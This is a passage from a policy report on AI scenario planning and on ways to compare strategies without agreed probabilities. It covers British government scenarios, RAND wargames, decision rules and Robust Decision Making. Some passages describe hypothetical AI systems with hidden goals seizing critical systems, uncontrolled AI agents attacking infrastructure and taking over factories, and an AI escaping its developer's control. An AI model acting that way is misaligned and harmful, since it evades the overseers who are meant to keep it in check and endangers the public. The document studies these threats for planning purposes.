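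Sarma and colleagues recommend asking for conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an event under each choice a planner might make. The Delphi study did this in a simple form with two scenarios, but it left "pragmatic precautions" so vague that experts may have imagined different policies. A regulator would learn more by asking for the chance of a serious incident with its present staff and the chance with fifty extra inspectors in place by 2028. Experts who disagree about both figures may still agree on the difference between them, which the regulator needs to decide whether the inspectors are worth hiring.

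## How are scenarios built, and do they improve plans?

Forecasts aren't comparable when each expert imagines different "pragmatic precautions". A written scenario avoids this by specifying in advance how capable AI is, who controls it and how people use it. Organisations build scenarios in quite different ways, and the evidence that scenarios improve judgement is thin and mixed.

### From 32 combinations to five stories

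The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is one of the fullest public accounts of how a government builds scenarios. The office, which advises British ministers on science, wrote these scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, and published them in April 2025.

The team began with 27 factors that were both important and uncertain, such as whether computing power would run short. It grouped them under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each heading, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For access, one extreme was that large technology companies keep control of the best systems, and the other was that start-ups and open-source developers offer systems people can run themselves. Five headings with two outcomes each give 32 combinations.

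To shorten the list, the team compared every outcome with every other and looked for pairs that could not sensibly occur together. Five headings make ten pairs, each with four combinations of outcomes, which gives 40 checks. Rejecting one pair of outcomes, such as very capable AI with open access, removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three headings can still vary in eight ways. One mistaken belief about how two factors interact can therefore eliminate a quarter of the possible futures. A second rejection removes between four and eight more. The team did keep a future with capable, open AI, and 13 combinations remained.

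Experts then voted to help choose the final five scenarios. They were looking for a diverse and interesting set, not necessarily a likely one. The team scored each scenario from 1 to 5 under every heading and wrote a story to fit its scores.

The stories contain no new action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy to each and work out what would change. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action, and the team deliberately left out any largely benign scenario.

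### What changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has six headings. It separates job losses from AI adoption because firms can use AI widely without cutting staff. Six headings with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations, but the office mostly revised its existing scenarios.

| 2026 scenario | What AI can do | What happens by 2030 | Closest 2023 scenario |
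|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Firms limit AI's autonomy, economic gains are small and defences contain most harms | AI Disappoints |
| Open Frontier | The same | Open models nearly match closed ones, many countries compete and misuse spreads | AI "Wild West" |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People still oversee most work, new jobs appear and the economy booms | None |
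| Transformation Economy | The same | Firms replace many office workers and much of the profit goes abroad | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Growth is rapid, the US and China race, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control over critical systems | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, with parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI |

All the scenarios now assume more capable AI. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code, beats experts at cyber-security, and completes software tasks that would take a person days. METR's time horizon for February 2026 is already 12 hours, or a day and a half of work. Progress in Slow Burn also continues until 2028, so no scenario covers an earlier stall. In the two middle scenarios, AI completes software tasks that could take a person a month or longer. METR's trends would reach month-long tasks by April 2028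 at the latest. The Government Office for Science drew on other evidence as well as METR's trend.

The revision also removed a useful case. In 2023, two scenarios had the highest score for capability, and one of them scored 4 out of 5 for safety. The office has merged them into Take-Off, which scores 1 for safety. A finance ministry can no longer use the set to examine a future in which AI outperforms every expert and still does what its owners want, even though tax revenue from wages could collapse in that future.

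The office also acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to wider use, although law, cost or public hostility could keep very capable systems out of most workplaces. The scores are rough judgements. Slow Burn, for example, scores 3 for access in the main text and 2 in an annex.

The office gives no likelihoods and states that estimating them is outside the report's scope. The design of the scenarios would also make likelihoods hard to interpret. The scenarios overlap, and the real future could mix them or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 per cent. In the 2023 edition, the office also called it implausible that the UK government would do nothing before 2030, so a scenario without government action, taken literally, has almost no chance of coming true. A meaningful probability would have to be conditional, such as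 the chance of something like Take-Off if ministers made no new policy.

### Three other designs

Some organisations vary fewer things at once. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, draws on expert opinion and the OECD's trial indicators of AI capability to describe four paths for AI progress, from a stall to an acceleration. The paths differ mainly in pace and do not overlap, which makes them easier to compare with evidence than the British scenarios. They also include an early stall, which the British set lacks. But an employment ministry would still have to work out what each path means for jobs.

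The International Monetary Fund did the reverse and held capability fixed. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out of a workshop in December 2025, where the IMF (2025) asked an invited group to assume that AI could do many cognitive and manual tasks. The group then considered how the technology might spread over five years and what that would mean for economic and financial policy. The resulting exercise compares two adoption paths. Holding capability fixed suits finance ministries and central banks, which have little influence over when AI reaches a given level but must deal with the effects. However, because both paths assume that AI succeeds, the exercise leaves out futures in which it disappoints investors. Slow Burn includes a market correction in 2028 that reduces credit and business investment in Britain, and people responsible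 for financial stability would want to test that possibility too.

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a single story told month by month, with two endings. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls it a "descriptive forecast", whereas the British office says its own scenarios are not forecasts. An advantage of giving dates is that the predictions can be checked and found wrong. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the other predictions were on track.

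In the story, published in April 2025, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would take 35 months, or until March 2028. This assumes that the shortfall stays constant, which is doubtful because the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. The forecasters also graded their own predictions, though the result they reported counted against their dates.

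Agreement between these sets of scenarios is weak evidence that they are right, because some of the same people worked on them. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, and the economist Anton Korinek both advised the British office on its 2026 edition. Korinek also chaired a session at the IMF workshop, and the British report cites the OECD paper.

### Scenario games

Players in a scenario game have to make decisions as the story unfolds. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the main argument for games, which is that even intelligent people cannot list things that have not occurred to them. Another player's question or an unexpected turn in the story can reveal what they missed.

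RAND's Infinite Potential series is the largest set of published games about advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In many of the games, they play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and lasts two turns. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but do not have to imitate anyone who has held it.

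In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a cyber-attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Players considered China, terrorists and a rogue AI system. They found that the best response to one culprit could rule out the best response to another. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan, but if an AI system had escaped control, they needed China's help to secure networks before it spread further. In the second turn, a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were taking over factories.

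Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as better protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But players doubted that the government could shut down only the dangerous machines, or that it knew which infrastructure to disconnect first.

Rich Girven, who works on the series, reported in autumn 2025 that the team had run 52 games using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player-hours. That works out at about 13 players a game. In RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the total is now in the hundreds. An exact number is hard to get from the published reports because they overlap. One report covers 26 games on economic and social disruption and a separate RAND report describes another 26, but both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society.

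Players in very different crises asked for similar things. They wanted the government to be able to examine an AI system quickly, trace an attack to its source, and follow a plan agreed in advance. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games in which China starts a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built it already. Players' advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had, and they had no independent way to check the company's claim. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, players in nearly every game warned that workers could lose jobs faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and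 colleagues, 2026) reports that players facing a biological threat asked for better surveillance and early warning.

These requests are useful evidence of gaps that informed people notice when they try to respond. A government can check many of these gaps directly, for example by asking whether any official knows how to disconnect a particular water system. Analysts can also rate the requested capabilities against a wider range of scenarios.

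The agreement among so many games is weaker evidence than it seems, because RAND asks players what capabilities and plans they would want, and its note-takers look for them. Almost any game will therefore end with a list of missing capabilities and plans. Nobody appears to have run the Robot Insurgency story with an ordinary criminal gang as the culprit. If players of that version made the same requests, the gaps would be in general cyber-defence, and a government could fix them without settling any question about AI. For the 26 games on economic and social disruption, RAND also used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, which staff then checked.

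Games are much weaker evidence of how real officials would act. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, and none of them risked starting a war or losing a career. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a commentator's account of six other RAND games, many players wanted to sabotage a Chinese AI system before the United States lost its access to Chinese networks. A real president might be more cautious because people could die, or more aggressive because the threat felt more immediate, and we can't tell which from the games. More generally, Schwabe (1994) wrote in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that gaming is "not a solution method" and that a good game produces better understanding.

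### Do scenarios improve judgement?

The best-known evidence against scenarios comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about two decades scoring experts' political forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked people to judge the chances of several possible futures for Canada, such as Quebec seceding, and for Japan. He then had them work through scenarios leading to those futures and judge the chances again. Their probabilities rose to a total of more than 100 per cent, even though at most one of the futures for each country could happen. Tetlock found that flexible thinkers, whom he called "foxes", were usually better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who organise their views around one big idea. Yet scenarios distorted the foxes' judgement more, apparently because they were better at imagining how each future could come about.

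The same thing could happen in a workshop on AI. Suppose an official starts with a 30 per cent chance that progress slows, 50 per cent that it continues and 20 per cent that it takes off. After a morning spent on each possibility, she rates them separately at 40, 60 and 35 per cent, a total of 135. Dividing each by 1.35 gives roughly 30, 44 and 26. She can spot and correct the inflation because the three possibilities do not overlap. If she doesn't write down numbers, or if the scenarios overlap, she may leave more worried about every scenario.

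Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even though the detail makes it less likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to picture.

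Adding details to a scenario can only lower its probability. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system escapes its developer's control by 2030. If one in five such cases involves a stolen model, and one in four of those starts in California, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.5 per cent. A scenario with ten steps, each 90 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened, has about a 35 per cent chance of being right throughout. *AI 2027* has many more steps, so some of its details were almost certain to be wrong, and those errors are a poor reason to dismiss its general argument.

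Detail in a scenario is more useful for testing a proposal than for predicting events. The AI Futures Project argues that many proposals for managing AGI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. For instance, a writer whose story includes a treaty to pause AI training has to decide who inspects the data centres and what happens when a country refuses entry, while an abstract argument for the treaty can skip both questions. Even an unlikely story can show that nobody has an answer to them.

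Other experiments have found benefits. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported that business students who worked with several scenarios widened the ranges around their estimates, which usually helps because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that scenario planning made management students less likely to change a decision when someone described the same facts differently. But students in a short experiment have much less at stake than a minister or chief executive.

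A 2015 study by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues is more relevant because it took place in the field, with experts who judged long-range investments. Using several scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall. They came to favour an investment if it did well in a scenario and to oppose it if it did badly, so whoever chooses the scenarios has some influence over the decision. The experts also preferred more flexible investments after considering several scenarios. This preference is probably the best experimental support for using scenarios under deep uncertainty, although the study did not track how the investments turned out.

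Long-term results are harder to find. Supporters often cite the oil company Shell, whose planners had considered a sharp rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973. People remember this example because it worked, so it doesn't settle whether scenarios generally improve plans. Comparing firms that use scenarios with firms that don't would not easily settle it either, since well-managed firms may be more likely to use them.

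The experiments suggest a few precautions that workshop organisers can take. They can collect private probabilities before anyone reads a scenario, use several scenarios that favour different choices, and check at the end that the probabilities of exclusive outcomes still add up to 100 per cent. These steps take little effort, and the records would help organisers judge whether the scenarios had changed anyone's mind for a good reason.

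### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

Planners who receive scenarios without likelihoods still have to decide how much attention each one deserves, and critics worry that they will pick whichever is most convenient. In a mild example, the British health department used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off when it adapted the 2026 scenarios, because it thought the important question was how the health service would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. Those three futures are not comfortable ones, but a plan to train fewer radiologists because AI will read the scans might work in all of them and still leave hospitals short of staff in Slow Burn, where public opposition discourages some uses of AI in health care. For that decision, leaving out Slow Burn would have the same effect as giving it no chance of happening.

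Critics also worry that planners will treat every scenario as equally likely. In 2023, two of the five British scenarios had the top score for capability, so a planner who weighted them equally would have given such advanced AI a 40 per cent chance by 2030. In 2026 the office merged the two, which would cut that figure to 20 per cent, but it did so because their themes overlapped, not because it thought very advanced AI was now half as likely. Equal weighting would also be a problem for the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, because the think tank chose its five scenarios, which run from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, partly to provoke thought.

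Planners who hedge across scenarios still have to weight them. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, recommends a "portfolio approach" that prepares for several scenarios. This is sensible advice, but a ministry with £100 million to spend has to decide how much goes to each. Dividing the money equally is also a judgement about how much each scenario matters.

Those who favour leaving out probabilities reply that invented ones end the discussion too soon. If an official puts Take-Off at 3 per cent, a busy minister may skip it, even though other experts would have said 30 per cent and the consequences would be enormous. If Augmented Growth gets 45 per cent, departments may treat it as the official forecast and stop testing their plans against the other scenarios. The Government Office for Science rightly argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty,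 but people can still use a rough probability to state what they believe so that others can challenge it.

Climate scientists had much the same argument in 2001, over emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published without probabilities. Stephen Schneider warned in *Nature* that readers would assign their own probabilities, and that different assumptions would give them very different odds of severe warming. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that the kind of probabilities used in natural science do not suit choices that societies have yet to make. Later experience supports Schneider's warning about readers, since many researchers and journalists came to treat RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario from a later set, as the expected result of business as usual. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this habit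 in *Nature* in 2020.

Scenario reports that don't give numerical probabilities still tend to describe likelihood in words. The Government Office for Science expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, which counts against the Open Frontier scenario, where many companies and countries compete. *AI National Security Scenarios*, based on an exercise that the Canadian think tank CIGI ran with the government's Privy Council Office, urges governments to deal with the most challenging scenarios immediately, partly because of their "increasing plausibility". A reader can't tell whether that means a rise from 1 to 2 per cent or from 20 to 40.

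The office is right not to assign probabilities to its full scenarios, which overlap and leave out government action. But experts could give a range of probabilities for each of the three capability levels behind them, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, because these levels do not overlap. The experts could include their reasons, and the office could publish their disagreement instead of an average. It could also ask any department that drops a scenario to explain why in writing. Generating thousands of futures by computer would avoid the vote on five, but planners would still have to decide which ones matter.

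Experts may not need to agree on how likely take-off is to support the same precaution. If the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of take-off is above 5 per cent, an expert who says 10 per cent and one who says 40 can both support it.

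## How can strategies be compared without agreed probabilities?

Experts who disagree about the chance of take-off can sometimes support the same precaution. The choice is harder when several strategies compete for the same budget and the best one depends on whose probabilities are right. Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing in that situation, and RAND researchers have developed a way to test plans against thousands of simulated futures. Planners can use these methods without an agreed forecast, but they still have to judge which futures to include and what counts as good enough, and those judgements can determine the result.

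### Four decision rules

Suppose a government is choosing between three AI strategies. It can wait and spend little, build general capacity that would help in many kinds of crisis, or start an emergency programme designed for very powerful systems. Officials score each strategy from 0 to 100 on how well it would turn out if AI progress slows, continues steadily or takes off.

| Strategy | Slowdown | Steady progress | Take-off |
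|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 | 50 | 5 |
| Build general capacity | 75 | 70 | 40 |
| Emergency programme | 35 | 60 | 60 |

The standard rule is to choose the strategy with the highest expected value, which is the average score weighted by the probability of each future. Suppose one official gives the three futures probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 5 = 73.5, compared with 70.5 for general capacity and 42.5 for the emergency programme, so she prefers to wait. A colleague who reverses the first and last probabilities gets 22.5 for waiting, 49.5 for general capacity and 57.5 for the emergency programme, and so prefers the emergency programme. Neither has made a mistake, and the rule cannot settle their disagreement.

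Maximin, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, requires no probabilities. The planner finds each strategy's worst score and chooses the strategy whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 5, 40 and 35, so the planner builds general capacity, which scores 40 at worst. This makes sense for a planner who could not survive a very bad result, but the rule ignores everything except the worst case. A maximin planner would prefer a strategy that scored 41 in all three futures to general capacity, giving up 34 points in a slowdown and 29 under steady progress to gain one point in a take-off.

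Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimax regret. Regret is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy available for that future. In a slowdown, for example, the best score is 90, so the emergency programme has a regret of 55.

| Strategy | Regret in slowdown | Regret in steady progress | Regret in take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 55 | 55 |
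| Build general capacity | 15 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Emergency programme | 55 | 10 | 0 | 55 |

A planner who minimizes maximum regret also builds general capacity. Unlike maximin, this rule counts missed opportunities, so the planner would reject the strategy that scores 41 everywhere, which has a regret of 49 in a slowdown.

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. In robust satisficing, planners set a minimum score and prefer the strategy that reaches it in the most futures. With a minimum of 40, general capacity passes in all three futures and the other two strategies pass in two each. But with a minimum of 35, the emergency programme also passes in all three. With a minimum of 50, every strategy passes in two futures, so this method gives planners no reason to prefer any of them.

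General capacity does well under all three rules that use no probabilities, but this result depends on the scores. If officials lowered its take-off score from 40 to 30, a maximin planner would switch to the emergency programme, while a planner using minimax regret would stay with general capacity. Officials who can't agree on the chance of take-off may find it just as hard to agree on whether general capacity would be worth 30 or 40 points if take-off happened.

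### The option nobody takes

Suppose a consultant proposes a fourth strategy, a crash programme that prepares for take-off at the expense of almost everything else. It scores 20 in a slowdown, 30 under steady progress and 100 in a take-off. The best score in a take-off rises from 60 to 100, which adds 40 points to each original strategy's regret in that future. The largest regrets are now 95 for waiting, 60 for general capacity, 55 for the emergency programme and 70 for the crash programme.

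A planner who uses minimax regret therefore drops general capacity and picks the emergency programme. Considering the crash programme has reversed the choice between the other strategies, even though the planner doesn't want it and nothing about the others has changed. Anyone who favours the emergency programme could win the argument by adding an extreme proposal to the list, without defending that proposal.

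Decision theorists count this as a defect because it violates a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called alpha, which requires that an option that wins from a list should still win after a losing option is removed. The emergency programme wins from the list of four, but loses to general capacity once the crash programme is gone. In elections, this is called the spoiler effect, in which a candidate with no chance of winning changes which of the others wins.

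In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad raise the same objection to satisficing rules that define "good enough" by regret. If a regret of 20 or less is acceptable, general capacity passes in all three futures before the consultant speaks but in only two afterwards, so it ties with waiting. They recommend a fixed minimum score instead. With a minimum of 40, general capacity still passes in all three futures, whatever other options are on the list.

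There is still a reasonable case for regret. Lempert, Popper and Bankes argue that decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight. A minister who expects a public inquiry, for example, has good reason to care about what else was possible. Mogensen and Thorstad think that spoiler effects matter much more, and that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and we then learned that nothing could have prevented it, nobody would have grounds for regret, but it would still be a catastrophe.

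Regret is more useful for describing a choice than for making it. The table of regrets shows officials how much they could lose by waiting if AI advances rapidly, and they can discuss that loss without using minimax regret to decide.

### Robust Decision Making

Planners rarely start with a finished table of strategies and futures. RAND researchers developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around 2000 to help them build and improve one. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RDM as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan, look for futures in which it fails, and then ask whether a different plan could cope with them.

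The insurer that may lose its AI service can process 2,200 claims a day with the service and 500 without it. Suppose its managers want to clear any backlog within 50 working days after the service returns.

Managers and analysts first frame the choice by agreeing on the goal, the possible plans, the uncertain factors and how these are related. Here, the uncertain factors are the length of the outage and the number of claims that arrive each day. The relationship is

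days to clear the backlog = outage in days × (daily claims − claims handled by hand) / (capacity with AI − daily claims).

Next, they run each plan through many futures. A full study might use thousands. This example uses nine, which combine outages of 5, 10 and 20 working days with 1,800, 2,000 and 2,100 claims a day. The current plan misses the target in six of them. Training enough staff to process 1,000 claims a day by hand reduces the failures to four.

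They then look for the conditions in which the plan fails. Three of the four remaining failures occur at 2,100 claims a day, when the trained staff miss the target even after a five-day outage. At that volume the insurer has spare capacity for only 100 claims a day once the service returns, so even a small backlog takes months to clear. Managers who had been arguing about how long an outage might last would learn that the volume of claims at the time also matters. In a larger study, analysts use statistical software to find the simplest set of conditions that separates most failures from most successes, a step called scenario discovery. The resulting scenarios are relevant to a particular plan, whereas the British government's hand-built AI scenarios have to serve many departments.

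The managers could now revise the plan to pay for enough AI capacity to process 2,500 claims a day in normal times, instead of training staff. The revised plan fails in only two futures. Finally, the analysts set out the trade-offs between the plans.

| Plan | Futures in which it fails, out of nine | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current plan | 6 | Any 20-day outage, a 10-day outage with 2,000 claims, or any outage with 2,100 |
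| Train staff | 4 | A 20-day outage with 2,000 claims, or any outage with 2,100 |
| Buy AI capacity | 2 | A 20-day outage with 2,000 or more claims |
| Do both | 1 | A 20-day outage with 2,100 claims |

Managers still have to choose once the table is complete. If training is far cheaper than extra capacity, they might accept the two additional failures. They might also go back to the first step and ask whether a second supplier would protect them better than either measure. Helgeson argues that methods of this kind contribute most by helping people frame a decision, a stage for which decision theory offers little guidance because it usually starts with the table already filled in.

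Analysts can also introduce probabilities at the end of an analysis. An early climate study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe, compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two. The researchers used 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent a much larger range. They mapped the probabilities at which each policy would be best, and found that the combination was preferable if severe climate damage and certain departures from standard economics were both at least moderately likely. Readers could use the map to see which policy their own beliefs favored. The last step in such a study is to search the remaining possibilities for a future that would overturn the recommendation.

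### From 120 failures to 25

Lempert and colleagues report a full application of RDM at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of southern California. In 2005 the agency drew up a 25-year plan to use 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, but did not consider climate change. Two years later, RAND began helping the agency re-examine the plan.

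The analysts tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, how well the agency carried out its projects, the price of imported water and the use of water-saving technology. They counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

Only three of the six uncertain factors were needed to explain the high costs. The plan was vulnerable only when precipitation fell by at least 10 per cent, the amount of it seeping into underground reservoirs dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency therefore had a specific combination of dangers to prepare for, which is much easier to discuss than 200 possible futures.

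RAND then compared ways to improve the plan. In one version, the agency would take the same first steps but check every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had grown too large, and act if it had. That change alone reduced the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose this version and added more recycling and storage of surplus water for dry years, which left 25 failures. Making all the proposed improvements would have prevented almost all the failures, but would have been much harder to carry out.

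The drop from 120 to 30 is a strong argument for plans that change as evidence arrives, as long as the agency acts when a check reveals a problem. In the model it always does, but a future board might put off an expensive project. RAND also lacked good cost data, so it had to rank the plans by how difficult they would be to implement. It reports that the analysis helped win support from ratepayers who doubted climate change. This is plausible, since they could accept the plan without accepting a climate forecast, but it is RAND's account of its own work.

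### When should imperfect cars be allowed on the road?

In another RAND study, *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tested policies for a narrow kind of AI, self-driving cars. They asked how safe the cars should be before governments allow their widespread use. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average American driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

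The 10 per cent policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions the researchers explored, and in the long term under all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports that the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

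Planners can choose most easily when one policy does better in every future, because they don't need probabilities or a special decision rule. But researchers can show this only for the futures they modelled and the outcome they counted. For example, if a few early crashes turned the public against self-driving cars for decades, a government that had waited to allow them might have saved more lives.

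The general strategies for advanced AI in the first table are harder to compare, because none of them is best in every scenario. The self-driving car study also had an obvious measure of outcomes, road deaths, and long experience of how often human drivers crash. A government deciding how far to restrict a powerful new model would have to weigh the risk of an attack against medical progress, economic growth and its position relative to other states, with no agreed way to measure them on a common scale.

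### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory, which measures how wrong a best estimate could be before a plan stops being good enough. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend choosing the option that produces a satisfactory outcome under the widest set of circumstances.

Suppose the insurer's best estimate is a ten-day outage with 2,000 claims a day. If it trains staff, it clears the backlog in exactly 50 days, which meets the target with no margin for error. If it buys AI capacity instead, it needs 30 days, and the outage could last almost 17 days, about two-thirds longer than expected, before the plan missed the target. If managers relaxed the target to 100 days, the trained staff could handle a 20-day outage and the extra AI capacity a 33-day one. Managers can therefore see how much room for a longer outage they give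 up by setting a stricter target.

This is simpler than RDM, since the analysts don't need to generate a large set of futures. But the answer depends heavily on the best estimate, which planners under deep uncertainty don't trust. A two-thirds margin is reassuring if outages usually last about ten days, but of little use if the supplier might withdraw its service for three months. Similarly, two planners who assumed that advanced AI would arrive in 2030 and 2050 respectively could each find a strategy with a comfortable margin and still recommend opposite things. RDM analysts would try to include both dates from the start.

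### Have planners used these methods for advanced AI?

Nobody appears to have published a complete RDM study of strategies for advanced AI. Researchers have mostly proposed such methods or tried out parts of them. In a pilot, for example, Mengesha and colleagues rated possible emergency capabilities under several decision rules, but on a far smaller scale than the California water study.

One likely reason is that RDM needs a model that connects actions to consequences. The water agency's analysts could calculate roughly how a drop in rainfall would affect supplies. Governments have no comparable model for estimating how much fifty more inspectors would reduce the chance that an AI system escapes its developer's control, or whether an export ban would slow a rival or make it work harder. Analysts could invent the missing equations and run them a million times, but the results would mostly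 reflect their own assumptions.

RDM could still help with narrower decisions about advanced AI. A regulator could test its recruitment plans against different growth rates for AI time horizons, and a hospital could test its staffing plans against different dates for reliable automated diagnosis. These studies could show whether a particular plan depends on AI arriving late, but they would not identify the best national strategy.

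Scenario games can supply some of what the models lack. Analysts could take the story of RAND's Robot Insurgency game, treat the attacker's identity as an uncertain factor, and look for responses that would work whoever the attacker is. Experts would have to judge how effective each response would be, so the result would be less precise than the water study but more systematic than a list of ideas from the players.

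### The case for robust satisficing

Planners can test a plan against many futures without accepting that they ought to choose whichever plan is good enough in most of them. Mogensen and Thorstad examine this rule for choosing plans, and begin by asking what sort of evidence could support it.

Defending robust satisficing as a practical rule of thumb requires a record of good results, which is hard to establish because planners have adopted these methods only recently and their decisions may take decades to play out. Existing evaluations look at how people use and perceive the tools, which doesn't show that their decisions turned out better. The failures of conventional forecasting are also weak evidence for robust satisficing, because they equally support any other alternative. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on arguments about what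 makes a choice reasonable.

The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't fix a single set of probabilities, but he takes the orthodox view that policymakers should still make their best guess and maximise expected value. Supporters of robust methods object that the best policy on one guess may be disastrous on another that fits the evidence equally well.

The example of the two officials shows why this objection is appealing. General capacity has an expected value 3 points lower than waiting under the first official's probabilities, but 27 points higher under her colleague's. It seems unwise to risk losing 27 points to gain 3 when the evidence doesn't favour either set of probabilities.

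When evidence is vague, some decision theorists let a planner hold a set of probability assignments, which requires a rule for choosing a strategy. A permissive rule allows any strategy that has the highest expected value on at least one assignment. If the set contains everything between the two officials' views, this rule allows all three strategies, so it doesn't help the planner choose. A more cautious rule selects the strategy whose lowest expected value across the set is highest, which is general capacity at 49.5. Mogensen and Thorstad object that both rules give a few extreme assignments too much influence and the moderate ones between them too little.

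Under the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, the best strategy is the one that has the highest expected value under the largest share of possible probability assignments. If every possible assignment to the three futures is weighted equally, general capacity has the highest expected value under about 65 per cent of them, the emergency programme under 22 per cent and waiting under 13 per cent.

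This way of voting has its own spoiler problem. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60 per cent of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone, so the mixture wins. But if there are two versions of the mixture with slightly different subsidies, its supporters may split 30 to 30, and the tax then wins with 40. Government policies nearly always come in many versions, so the outcome could depend on how finely officials happened to divide them.

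Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Supporters of the mixture could approve of both versions, so they would not split their vote. This is Mogensen and Thorstad's main argument for looking for strategies that are good enough in many cases rather than best in many cases. The argument works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed in advance and doesn't change when new options appear.

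Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge gaps in the argument. Approval voting may be better than giving each voter a single vote, but other voting systems may be better still, and some of them don't need a standard for "good enough". A satisficing planner could also end up with two strategies that are acceptable in every future, even though one is better than the other in all of them. The obvious remedy is to apply the standard first and then discard any strategy that another one beats in every future. They reach no firm verdict on robust satisficing, but treat it as a serious proposal that needs a clearer statement and a better defence.

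### Do the futures smuggle in probabilities?

Bayesians, who think reasonable people should express uncertainty as probabilities, have a more basic objection. They argue that anyone who prefers a plan because it succeeds in more futures has given each future a weight, usually an equal one, and so has used probabilities without admitting it or having to explain where they came from.

The insurer's results show this problem. If the insurer trains staff, it misses its target in four of nine futures when the analysts test 1,800, 2,000 and 2,100 claims a day, but in only two of nine when they test 1,800, 1,900 and 2,000. The plan looks twice as safe in the second test, although the analysts have learned nothing new about how many claims will arrive.

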